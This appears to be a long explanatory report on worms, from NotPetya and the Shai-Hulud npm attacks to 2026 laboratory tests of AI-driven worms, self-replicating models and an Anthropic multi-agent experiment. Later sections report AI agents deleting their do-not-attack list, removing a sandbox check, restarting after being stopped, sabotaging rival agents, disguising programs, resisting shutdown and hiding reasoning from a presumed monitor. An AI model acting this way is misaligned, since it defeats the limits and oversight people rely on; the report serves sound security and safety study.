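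A loss of $118 billion is not believable either. The study weighted every firm equally, even though the largest quarter of the customers held about four-fifths of the assets. Firms of that size probably have many suppliers, and customers with many suppliers showed no loss. The study is good evidence that customers lost money, but weak evidence of how much.

The estimate also has a wide margin of error, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.1 to 2.5 points, or $0.7 billion to $14 billion by the paper's conversion method. Some of the similar firms may have gained business from the affected ones, which would make the difference between the two groups larger than the real loss. Some sales were also delayed rather than lost. For example, the German company Beiersdorf moved €35 million of sales from one quarter to the next.

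Gofman (2020), who discussed the paper at a Cleveland Fed conference, listed computer systems as a separate channel through which an attack can reach a company's customers. If the worm infected some customers directly, part of their loss is direct damage, and adding the two totals could count that part twice.

The omissions are probably larger. Crosignani and colleagues left out all firms in Ukraine, where the worm did the most damage, as well as firms in Russia, private companies, hospitals and government agencies. They also left out some large victims, such as the law firm DLA Piper, because they had no data on their customers. Other victims may never have reported their losses. Powell believed the worm had damaged about 600 companies, including two in the United States that suffered more than Maersk, but he did not name them or explain how he knew.

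No published calculation establishes the White House figure of $10 billion. The $1.8 billion in reported losses is a fairly secure minimum, and the true total was certainly higher and could well have been $10 billion. Adding $1.8 billion and $7.3 billion gives $9.1 billion, but this sum is probably close to the White House figure by coincidence, because the study omits Ukraine and nobody knows what the White House included.

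### Damage on the attacker's own side

NotPetya also infected two of Russia's largest state-owned companies, the oil producer Rosneft and the gas company Gazprom, according to Steinberg and colleagues. Microsoft listed Russia among the countries where it had seen infections. Neither account gives a figure for the losses, which may have been small.

Writers disagree about whether the attackers meant to hit anyone outside Ukraine. Crosignani and colleagues say the worm spread beyond its target inadvertently. Steinberg and colleagues think Russia also wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. If so, the damage to Maersk may have been intended. It is much harder to see why Russian military intelligence would have wanted to infect Rosneft, an oil company controlled by the Russian state.

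Some of the attackers' choices kept NotPetya mostly in Ukraine. They released it through a Ukrainian tax program, and it did not search the open Internet. Microsoft thought the worm's limited reach was by design, because it spread for only a limited time before restarting the machine, Channel Post MEA reported. But the restart also led to the encryption, so the time limit may have been meant only to make the damage happen soon. The limit was a weak restraint, since the worm needed only seven minutes to get through most of Maersk.

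The backdoor in M.E.Doc could collect data, so the attackers may have known which organizations they would infect first. They probably did not know how far each organization's network extended, or which foreign headquarters had an open connection to an office in Kyiv or Odessa. To spare Russian companies reliably, they would have had to write an exemption into the worm before releasing it, and either they did not write one or it failed.

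## Shai-Hulud, 2025: a worm that spread through shared software packages

NotPetya reached its first victims through updates to one tax program, while Shai-Hulud spread entirely through software updates. Named after the giant sandworms in *Dune*, Shai-Hulud appeared in September 2025 in npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. It used stolen credentials to add copies of itself to other people's software. A larger wave followed in November, and several successors appeared in 2026.

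### What one developer's credentials can reach

Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are pieces of ready-made code that other people maintain. They download these packages from registries such as npm. GitHub, which owns npm and also hosts software projects, says that people publish over 30,000 packages to npm each day. Packages use other packages, so a developer who installs one often receives code from many strangers.

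A package's maintainer can publish a new version using a token, a string of characters that works like a password. Tokens are often stored on the maintainer's computer or on a build server, which assembles and tests software automatically. Anyone who copies the token can publish under the maintainer's name, and many projects will install the new version without anyone looking at it.

*Small World with High Risks* (2019) measured how far that access extends. In 2018, 391 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 in 2015. Twenty maintainers together could reach more than half of the registry. These figures describe potential reach, since a project set to use an older version won't install an altered one.

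### September 2025

GitHub learned of the worm on September 14. How it started is uncertain. Unit 42 (2025), Palo Alto Networks' research team, suspects it began with emails that imitated npm and asked developers to update their login settings. Wiz, another security firm, connects it to an August attack on Nx, a development tool, in which attackers stole GitHub tokens.

When a developer installed an infected package, the worm ran automatically and searched the machine for credentials. It sent them to the attackers and posted them in a new public repository, or project folder, in the victim's GitHub account. If it found an npm token, it logged in as the victim, added itself to the victim's other packages and published them as new versions. Developers who installed those versions were then infected too. According to Unit 42, the attackers did not have to direct any of this.

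*Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports more than 500 infected packages. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* also reports removing more than 500. But *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions, so CISA's figure may count versions of the same package separately.

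### The second wave

The second wave began on November 24. Datadog's *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) lists 796 infected packages, which together had over 20 million downloads a week. Security Boulevard's *Shai-Hulud 2.0* (2025) puts the count at 754 as of November 26. The worm infected more than 12,000 machines at hundreds of organizations, including over a third of the Fortune 100, according to Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*.

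Most of those machines did not pass the worm on. Datadog lists 1,092 infected versions, and each must have come from a machine with a usable token. On these figures, at most about one infected machine in eleven spread the worm through npm. But one machine could infect up to 100 packages, and some packages had many users. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* traces over 60 percent of infections to two packages. The growth equation fits this worm badly because it assumes that every infected machine is equally likely to infect others.

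If the November version found no npm token and had no way to post stolen data on GitHub, it tried to delete every file the user could change in their home directory, where people usually keep their documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Datadog's analysis does not show that every infection attempted this deletion.

The fallback that erased files probably ran rarely. When the worm found no GitHub token on a machine, it looked for one among the secrets it had already published from earlier victims, and hundreds were available. Wiz estimates that only 23 percent of infections were on developers' own machines. The rest were mostly on build servers, which rarely hold the only copy of anything. On a laptop, though, the fallback could have erased work saved nowhere else. None of these analyses includes a count of the machines that lost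 files.

### Why patched machines caught it

Slammer and WannaCry entered through flaws that Microsoft had already patched. Shai-Hulud entered through packages that developers installed themselves, and the tokens it stole were valid. It therefore needed no flaw in the victim's operating system, and keeping a computer fully patched did not reduce its exposure.

Updating quickly could even increase the risk, because the newest version of a package was the infected one. CISA advised developers to stay on versions released before September 16, roughly the opposite of the usual advice to install patches promptly. Since July 2026, GitHub's update tool has waited three days before proposing a new version, although it still proposes security fixes immediately.

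Flaws helped start some waves. Wiz reports that in November the attackers first got in through a weakness in how some projects had set up their automated builds. Fixing it would have protected those projects, but not the people who installed their packages.

### Removing it from the registry

Almost every Shai-Hulud infection began with a download from the npm registry, so its operator, GitHub, could cut off the supply. Nobody could do that with Slammer, because 75,000 machines were sending it out. In September, GitHub removed the infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. In November, the last infected package that Datadog saw appeared at 6 p.m. UTC on the first day. Simulations of Code Red had shown how hard it was to filter nearly every path between vulnerable machines on the open Internet, whereas GitHub controlled most of the paths that Shai-Hulud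 used.

Even so, by the end of that day the worm had created more than 25,000 public repositories of stolen data. GitHub scans each new package version for malware, but a person checks each detection before the company acts. Hundreds of new packages a day contain malicious code, and automatic blocking with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would also block hundreds of legitimate ones.

Removing the infected packages from npm didn't remove the copies people already had. From November 25 to December 24, the worm created another 100 to 200 repositories a day. Wiz traced about 5 percent of these late infections to companies' private copies of the registry and to files stored on build servers. More than 90 percent came from an infected add-on for code editors. The add-on's registry had withdrawn the infected version and restored the previous one, but editors update only to a higher version number,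 so those with the infected version kept it. On December 24, after Wiz prompted them, the add-on's developers released a clean version with a higher number. Within five days, the worm was creating only a handful of new repositories a day.

The other remedy was to revoke the stolen credentials. Wiz found that over 60 percent of the leaked npm tokens still worked in early December.

| Credential | Share revoked | Still valid |
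|---|---|---|
| GitHub tokens | Over 95 percent | Dozens |
| npm tokens | Over 90 percent | About a dozen |
| Cloud service credentials | About 50 percent | Hundreds |
| Keys for AI services | Low | More than 200 |

The two highest rates are for services that GitHub runs. For most of the others, each victim had to notice the leak and replace the key. This was hard because the worm often posted one victim's secrets under another victim's account, so a company's keys could have leaked even if it found nothing in its own account.

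### Why a published secret stays lost

Once a company replaces a stolen key, the published copy stops working. But replacing the key doesn't undo what a thief already did with it or take back information the thief read. Deleting the public repositories from GitHub doesn't delete any copies downloaded while they were public, and Wiz alone collected more than 29,000 of them. In September, the worm also made some victims' private repositories public, and that source code can't be made secret again or replaced as a key can.

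Credentials leaked by a worm can do harm after the outbreak. The November worm exposed the GitHub token and Chrome Web Store credentials of Trust Wallet, which makes software for holding cryptocurrency. On December 25, the company reported that a malicious update to its browser extension had led to thefts of $7 million. It said with "high confidence" that the thefts were probably related to the worm, and it promised to cover its users' losses. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that attackers can also keep stolen tokens and use them to start a new campaign months later.

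No one knows how many secrets were lost, and the largest figures exaggerate the number. Wiz found up to 400,000 different strings that looked like secrets, but could confirm only about 10,000 (2.5 percent). More than half of those were access tokens that expired quickly. Wiz still puts the minimum at thousands of critical secrets from hundreds of companies. The loss might have been larger, but the file meant for secrets held in cloud services was always empty, apparently because of a programming error.

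### Successors in 2026

Worms of this kind became common in 2026. The table lists some of the main waves, with Unit 42's counts for April to June.

| Date | Main target or name | Infected packages |
|---|---|---|
| April 29 | Tools for SAP business software | 4 |
| May 11 | TanStack, a set of web development tools | 169 in npm, and others in PyPI |
| May 19 | Tools for charts and maps | 323 |
| June 1 | Red Hat cloud services | At least 32 |
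| August 4 | ChainDrop | 400 to 868 |

The May 11 wave probably had the most lasting consequences. It began through weaknesses in TanStack's automated build system, not with a stolen credential, and published 84 infected files in six minutes. The files carried valid certificates of where they had been built, because the project's own system had built them. The worm also spread to PyPI, the main registry for Python. The next evening, the worm's source code appeared on GitHub. GitHub took it down, but copycats had already begun to use it.

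For up to 24 hours after infecting a machine, this version also kept checking whether the stolen GitHub token still worked, and it deleted the user's home directory if someone had revoked the token. Victims therefore had to remove the worm before revoking the token. *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (Antipov, 2026) reported a similar danger in October, when a worm infected the official package of a company called Tensorlake.

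ChainDrop reached the most widely used packages. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that it started from one maintainer's account and that the first 430 or so infected packages had a combined two billion installs a month. That figure covers every version of the packages in an ordinary month, including repeated installs on the same machines, so it is not an estimate of infections. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* gives two counts of infected packages, more than 400 from Microsoft and at least 868 from the security firm Aikido.

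The April and August worms quit if a computer's language was set to Russian. This is a crude way to exempt Russian companies, since their build servers may well run in English. NotPetya had no exemption that worked for Russian companies.

GitHub responded to these attacks in May by introducing an option that holds each new version until the maintainer approves it with a second form of identification. In June it announced that npm would stop running packages' installation scripts by default, which removes the step that most of these worms had used to start. By late September, Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, had described a worm in both npm and PyPI that started only when somebody ran the package normally. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reported that a worm researchers had already documented got past npm's malware scanning in four package releases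 that month.

### The part AI played

Unit 42 judged with moderate confidence, based on the comments and emojis in one script, that the attackers had used a language model to help write part of the September worm. This evidence is weak, because programmers also write comments and emojis without a model's help. When it ran, the worm did not use an AI model to choose where to spread next.

Evidence about victims' AI coding tools is firmer. Unit 42 notes that the Nx attack in August 2025 had already used AI command-line tools to explore infected machines. The worm of April 29, 2026 copied the settings files of Claude, Anthropic's AI system, along with other data. It also placed its own files in victims' repositories, in the folders where Claude and Microsoft's code editor keep their settings. ChainDrop did the same, and Microsoft explains that using either tool later could restart the worm after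 the original installation had finished. A colleague who opened the project could infect their own machine without installing the infected package.

In these cases the AI tool only started a program that somebody had already written, as the ordinary code editor did. The April worm also signed its changes with Claude's name and labeled them as routine updates, presumably so that developers would accept them.

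## Worms driven by AI models: the laboratory experiments of 2026

The Morris worm, Slammer, WannaCry, NotPetya and Shai-Hulud were all fixed worms, meaning their creators programmed every method of spreading before release. An adaptive worm uses an AI model to work out a new way into each machine it reaches. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe building one and running it on an isolated network. In a week it copied itself to an average of about 20 of the 33 machines, and nobody directed it after the start. But the network had almost no defenses and the researchers supplied the computing power, so the experiment doesn't show how far such a worm would spread elsewhere.

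### An open-weight model and 33 machines

The researchers, most of them in Toronto and one in Cambridge, called their test network FakeCorp. It simulated a company's Linux servers, Windows machines and smaller connected devices such as cameras and printers. Every machine had at least one weakness of a kind that real attackers use. Some were published flaws, including the one that EternalBlue exploits. Others were set-up mistakes, such as default passwords or a service that anyone could use without logging in.

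The worm ran on an open-weight model, an AI model that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Guan and colleagues don't name the model, but they say it came out in 2025 and fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and that they gave it no extra training. Models of this size tend to lose track of long tasks and make errors in code, so the researchers added a harness, ordinary software that divided each attack into stages, supplied relevant information and made the model abandon approaches that kept failing. They think earlier evaluations underrated small models by testing them without a good harness. They have withheld the code and much of the harness's design.

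In each of 15 runs, the researchers started the worm on one machine, gave it no information about the network, and left it alone for seven days.

| Average per run | Machines | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm identified the planted weakness | 31.3 | 95 percent |
| Worm took full control | 23.1 | 70 percent |
| Worm started a copy of itself | 20.4 | 62 percent |

The worm exploited 23.1 of the 31.3 machines whose weakness it had identified. That is 73.8 percent of those machines, not of the whole network, as the paper says. The longest chain of copies was seven generations long, and the average was about five.

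The two lower rows of the table are more reliable than the top row. Because the worm could alter its own logs, the researchers also inspected each machine directly for signs of a takeover and a running copy. For the top row, they relied on another AI model to judge whether the worm's description of a weakness matched the one they had planted.

The worm gained full control of a machine in only 44 percent of its attempts. The most common reason for failure was that the model chose a suitable attack but wrote faulty code for it. Other copies of the worm could try again. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 69 percent after two attempts and 82 percent after three. The averages imply somewhat more than 50 attempts per run, or fewer than two per machine, so the worm might have taken over more machines with more time. However, its spread was already slowing because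 the remaining machines were harder to take over.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The harness could look up public documents about these flaws, which in at least two cases included instructions for exploiting them. With that help, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

| Flaw | Software | Successful attempts |
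|---|---|---|
| Dirty Frag | Linux | 15 of 17 |
| Copy Fail | Linux | 13 of 23 |
| Marimo flaw | A programming tool | 13 of 27 |

Guan and colleagues say that a worm like this could start exploiting a new flaw within hours of its publication, though the experiment did not measure that delay. They note that attackers were exploiting the Marimo flaw within 10 hours of its disclosure, so a worm that took hours would be about as fast as attackers already are.

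### Why one patch does not stop it

Microsoft's March 2017 patch would have kept WannaCry out of any machine that had the patch installed, but on FakeCorp it would have fixed the planted weakness on only one machine, and the AI-driven worm would have kept spreading through the others.

Patching a fixed worm's short list of flaws has not always been enough to interrupt its spread, contrary to what Guan and colleagues write. NotPetya used stolen passwords to enter patched machines, and Shai-Hulud needed no flaw in its victims' operating systems. An adaptive worm differs from a fixed one because its author doesn't have to know in advance which weaknesses the victims have. Defenders who capture a copy therefore can't work out from its code everything they need to fix.

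A worm like this still needs weaknesses to exploit. It used no zero-days and did not need a rare exploit like the one the NSA lost. A fully patched, correctly configured machine would probably have kept it out, but few companies have all their machines in that state.

Part of the worm was also fixed code, because the model made so many errors when installing copies of itself that the researchers wrote tools to do most of that work. The model still dealt with installations that went wrong. With these tools, the worm started a copy on 88 percent of the machines it had taken over.

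### Running on its victims' computers

Slammer was 404 bytes long and ran on any machine it infected. A language model needs far more computing power, which Guan and colleagues designed their worm to take from the machines it infects. The worm installs the model on machines with a suitable graphics processor, and copies on weaker machines, such as cameras, send their prompts to those machines. Each new infection therefore costs the attacker nothing, and no AI company can stop the worm by closing an account. The researchers estimate that manufacturers have shipped 15 to 20 million processors for data centers in four years, most of them large enough to run the model.

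The researchers had only 30 graphics processors for all 15 main runs, so they pooled them outside the test network and let every copy of the worm use them. The main runs therefore did not test whether the worm could run its model on processors it had captured. The researchers tested installation separately, on the five machines that were supposed to have graphics processors, and gave the worm the administrator passwords at the start. It set up a working model and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts. The worm has not yet spread for a week on captured processors alone in any run.

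In the main runs, every copy's questions went through the first machine to reach the pool, so disconnecting that machine would have cut all the copies off from the model. The paper's claim that the worm has no single point of control whose removal would halt it therefore describes the design rather than those runs.

The growth equation predicts exponential growth at first, but this worm infected machines at a roughly steady rate, perhaps because new copies were sharing a fixed amount of computing power. Guan and colleagues warn that a worm starting with a single graphics processor might spread more slowly than theirs did.

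### Choices after the release

Like Morris, someone who writes an adaptive worm makes no more decisions after releasing it, but the model keeps choosing targets and methods. Some of its choices on FakeCorp defeated precautions the researchers had built into the worm.

The worm took several actions that the researchers had not asked for, some of which undid their precautions. One precaution was a list of machines that the worm was not to attack. At various points it found the list and deleted the address of the machine it was about to target. Another precaution was a check that each new copy was running inside the laboratory's simulated computers. The check wrongly blocked copies on some systems, and on several occasions the worm removed it and tried again. In two runs the worm also arranged for a copy to restart after someone had stopped it.

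None of this let the worm out, because the barriers that contained it ran on the host computers, outside the simulated machines. But an adaptive worm may remove built-in limits that hinder its spread. WannaCry's kill switch, and the exemption in some later worms for computers set to Russian, depended on the code staying unchanged in every copy.

One run, which the researchers left out of the averages, showed how hard it can be to remove a worm. They had accidentally packaged the network's management passwords with it. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread much faster than usual. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand, but they missed one that still had the passwords, and it started a second wave of infections.

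### Models that copy themselves

Other groups had already tested the copying step. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could make running copies of themselves. Meta's model did so in 50 percent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 percent. The researchers later tested 32 models, and 11 copied themselves. Guan and colleagues point out that such tests don't show that a model can break its way through a varied network.

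Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided self-replication into smaller steps. Their benchmark, RepliBench, has 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing the model on new computers and keeping it running there. They concluded that none of the five leading models they tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the steps and were improving rapidly.

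In tests published on May 7, 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, set up vulnerable computers and told AI models to both break into them and replicate. A model had to enter a computer through one of four kinds of flaw, install the necessary software, copy the weights across and start a working copy, which could then attack the next computer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen 3.6 each succeeded in 33 percent. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that success rates a year earlier were 6 percent for Anthropic's models and zero for OpenAI's.

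Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of Claude and GPT-5.4, so these models must have been installing copies of some other model. The 81 percent figure therefore measures skill at breaking in and setting up a model. The relevant figure for a model that copies itself is Qwen's 33 percent.

### Television boxes instead of data centers

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a report for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) consider a worm that would run on cheap household devices instead of expensive processors. Owners rarely secure these devices, which include smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. Zhou and Freeman think small models may be only months away from being able to spread this way.

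In one test, a model with 26 billion parameters, or weights, ran across 15 Android television boxes. The boxes cost about $55 each (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*) and had only 4 gigabytes of memory each (Landymore, 2026, *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices*), so they had to share the model. Together they produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second, which is about 34,000 a day.

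The worm on FakeCorp needed hundreds of calls to its model for each target. If a target takes 300 calls and the model writes 500 tokens per call, the 15 boxes would need four or five days to produce the 150,000 tokens for each target. The worm would have to capture 15 more boxes to run a second copy of the model. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, which on these assumptions would require easier targets or a smaller and faster model.

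In a test of spreading, the larger model GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated Android devices on a closed network in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. One model with 9 billion parameters did get an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware it tried. Zhou and Freeman calculate that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2's performance in these tests by the end of 2026.

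Saxton ran a smaller test at home, with a 1-billion-parameter model on the computer that controls the lights. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices and did not exist.

Spreading was easy in the test because the simulated devices had a maintenance connection that required no password, so Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper limit. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also mentions that the tests left out some security steps. Critics quoted in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the controlling model ran elsewhere and that the experiments did not show self-replication. They are right that the experiments did not show the whole process. The television boxes ran a model slowly, and a stronger model spread between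 simulated devices, but no model both ran on captured devices and spread from them. Zhou and Freeman concede, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems. Malicious programs have infected household devices for years. The Mirai botnet of 2016, for example, consisted largely of cameras and home routers. A program that could work out how to use a device its author had never seen would be new.

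### Would it spread on a defended network?

The strongest objection to all these tests is that the targets were too easy to attack. On FakeCorp, every machine had a weakness and could reach every other machine, and nobody was watching for intruders. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, made the same complaint about Palisade's tests in remarks to the *Guardian*, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the results might look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring.

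Guan and colleagues reply that they wanted to learn whether a small model could reason its way into many different machines, not whether it could find a few weak machines among many sound ones or avoid detection. On their project page, they concede that even basic barriers between parts of a network would substantially limit the worm. So the 62 percent is not a forecast for a real company. But the finding that one program got into machines with dozens of different weaknesses does not depend on how common those weaknesses are.

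Another objection is the size of the models. Watkins, one of the experts whom Live Science interviewed, said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would probably attract attention, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present. That is a good argument about the largest models, but the FakeCorp model had to fit into 80 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second office network could carry in about 11 minutes. Most infected machines would not need a copy, because they could send prompts to a machine that had one. Still, 80 gigabytes is about 200 million times the size of Slammer, and a transfer that large is easier to notice than Slammer's single packet.

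Guan and colleagues also deliberately gave the FakeCorp worm no means of concealment, to limit the danger of misuse. It left regular traces that monitoring software could look for, such as repeated use of the same stolen passwords on different machines. They warn that an attacker could direct the same model to evade detection. They did not test how well it would do this, and a small model that often writes faulty attack code might also be bad at evading detection.

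The worm spread slowly, which favors defenders. It took about five days to reach half of FakeCorp, an average of 3.3 machines a day. Even if a single copy could infect machines at that rate, defenders who isolated each infected machine within seven hours would, on average, stop it before it infected another. For Slammer, the same reasoning gives about 12 seconds. A company with staff on duty could act within seven hours, provided that something alerted them and that they found every copy. Household devices such as television boxes have no such staff watching them, so a worm that doubled every few days could spread among them for a long time before anyone looked.

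Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told the *Guardian* that the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Palisade's rising success rates support part of this claim, since they show models getting better at breaking into poorly secured computers, but the tests did not include defenders trying to remove the copies.

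None of these researchers reports an adaptive worm outside a laboratory. Guan and colleagues say their worm has never run beyond its test network. The Shai-Hulud worms used their victims' AI tools only to start programs that people had already written. But the researchers were not looking for real attacks, so their experiments cannot rule out an adaptive worm that nobody has recognized.

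## Coding agents that released self-copying programs against each other, 2026

On August 13, 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which three copies of one Claude model sabotaged one another, partly with what Anthropic calls "self-replicating malware." Each copy had received an ordinary programming job, but the jobs were incompatible. Nobody had asked the copies to spread, whereas in the laboratory tests of adaptive worms, researchers told AI models to spread or set them up to do so.

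The experiment is one of several in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous behavior in the company's models. The team describes the sabotage in some detail but says little about the self-copying code. It does not report how many runs produced such code or whether any copy moved from one machine to another.

### One program, three languages

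The three agents worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth virtual machine held a backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, written in Python. Anthropic told each agent to move the backend to a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). At first, none of them had any information about the others. Each run lasted up to four hours.

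The agents could not all succeed, because each was trying to make its own version the live one. Suppose the Rust agent finishes and switches its version on. The Go agent then finds a Rust program where its own should be and replaces it. When the Rust agent next checks, its program is gone, and nothing in its instructions explains why. One agent predicted "an infinite deploy war" that would leave the live system unusable.

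Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each of the five models named in its results: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. That makes 600 episodes and 1,800 agents.

### From interference to sabotage

Each agent was only following its instructions, but all the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. The agents then began to protect their own work and attack their rivals'. They disabled one another's user accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly searched for a rival's running programs and shut them down. They also planted malicious code that looked as if another agent had written it.

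Some agents set out to disguise their programs. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent gave its shutdown program a harmless-looking name to make it harder for a rival to find and stop.

Anthropic calls the sabotage in general "self-replicating", but none of these examples has to involve copying. The most likely purpose of self-copying code is persistence, since a rival that deletes one copy leaves the others running. Morris had a similar reason for making his worm ignore its own check for existing copies one time in seven. But Anthropic does not explain what the copies were for, so persistence is an inference from the agents' other behavior.

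It is also unclear whether the code was a worm. The accounts and programs the agents attacked appear to have been on the fourth machine, which all three agents could use. If the copies stayed there, they multiplied without spreading between computers. The code did not need an exploit to run there, because at least some agents had administrator rights. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that the researchers had granted those rights.

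The experiment lasted four hours, and Anthropic does not say when the first self-copying code appeared. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, says the agents went from a conflict over code to self-replicating malware in four hours, but the code could have appeared much sooner. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models ended within two hours.

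### Force, surrender and truce

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. In some runs, one agent won by force, usually by revoking the others' access. In others, all but one agent gave up. A run counted as a truce if all three agents agreed to a resolution. The remaining runs were still unsettled when time ran out.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models, ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce, and Anthropic counted those runs as truces. An agent could therefore have released self-copying code in a run that counted as a truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can resort to force sooner.

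In many of the truces, agents apologized in notes attached to their code, removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. Krell's claim that the agents did not report their malicious actions to their operators afterward cannot be true of those runs. The agents could clean up because they could still reach the machines they had tampered with, whereas Morris had no access to the copies of his worm.

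Several Mythos 5 groups chose a language by comparing how well the program ran in each one. In one group, the Rust agent proposed the comparison because it expected Rust to win, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping." The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and dropped their own assignments. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes that two of the three users in such a case do not get what they asked for.

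Anthropic reports varying only the model in this experiment. It reports no runs in which the agents lacked administrator rights, knew about one another from the start, or were told to consult a person before changing someone else's work. Several security specialists quoted by TechRadar recommend giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. The commentary adds that a coordinator with real authority could have chosen one language before work began. Either measure would probably have helped. For example, an agent without administrator rights could not easily have disabled another's account. But the experiment can't show how much either measure would have affected the self-copying code.

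### What the agents wrote about their aims

Claude models write out their reasoning before they act, and Anthropic published a few short excerpts. All of them concern the assigned task or the conflict over it, and none includes a goal of surviving, spreading, or controlling the machines for any purpose beyond the migration. The Opus 4.6 agent that planned to disguise its program listed building the Rust version as its first step. A Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access, which it called "potentially harmful to real colleagues," and weighed that harm against the downside of an endless conflict.

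The excerpts also show that some agents recognized what they were doing as wrong. After one conflict, an Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." (A daemon is a program that runs in the background.)

These records are incomplete because Anthropic chose a handful of excerpts from 1,800 agents, and a model's written reasoning can leave out things that affect its behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report issued with Mythos 5 in June, describes tests that directly examined the model's internal activity. The tests found that Mythos 5 took some actions that it internally registered as undesirable, and that it sometimes considered how a grader would score its work but almost never wrote this down. So the lack of any further motive in the excerpts is only weak evidence that the agents had none.

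The stated plans deserve more trust because they match what the agents did. For example, the Opus 4.6 agent planned a disguise, and Anthropic separately reports that agents deployed code disguised as a rival's. The truces are also evidence that the agents didn't value their copies as ends in themselves, since an agent that did would have had little reason to delete them once the dispute was over. This reasoning doesn't apply to the runs that ended by force or never settled.

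The models may also have suspected that they were being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that possibility. In the company's other tests, artificially reducing this suspicion did not dramatically change the model's behavior. Anthropic does not report checking for such suspicion in the experiment with the three languages.

### The earlier conflict over mathematics problems

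Anthropic says a behavior it had "observed in real-world deployment" inspired the experiment, but does not say what the behavior was. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* makes the slightly stronger claim that the experiment was designed to mirror that behavior. The best candidate is an incident in the Mythos 5 system card, which uses the same name, "multiagent turf wars," but Anthropic does not connect the two.

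Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems, and a faulty set-up sometimes placed several of them in the same working folder. They shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could make to an outside service. Many agents shut down others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. They gave their programs disguised names, started decoys and wrote background programs to stop duplicates. The system card does not mention any code that copied itself.

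The agents wrongly believed that a filter was reading their written reasoning and stopping their programs whenever it found certain keywords, so some decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary." This is another reason for caution about such records, because the agents misunderstood their situation and were willing to change how they wrote when they believed someone was monitoring them.

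The mathematics incident weakens the objection that the later conflict was artificial. Anthropic had not given these agents contradictory goals, and they fought only because they had to share a workspace. Anthropic found just one such case in its monitoring of internal use, which covered both ordinary work and test runs, and it does not say which kind this was. The case shows that agents can start such a conflict without anyone arranging it, but not that they then write self-copying code.

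### Four machines and identical agents

The August experiment cannot show how often anything like this happens in practice, because the researchers created the conflict. The agents' programs could infect at most four machines, so N in the growth equation was too small for copying speed to matter much. The code also did not have to get into an unfamiliar computer, as the worm on FakeCorp did. A company where several agents share one server could suffer the same sabotage, but worldwide spread would require a large population of vulnerable machines, which this experiment did not have.

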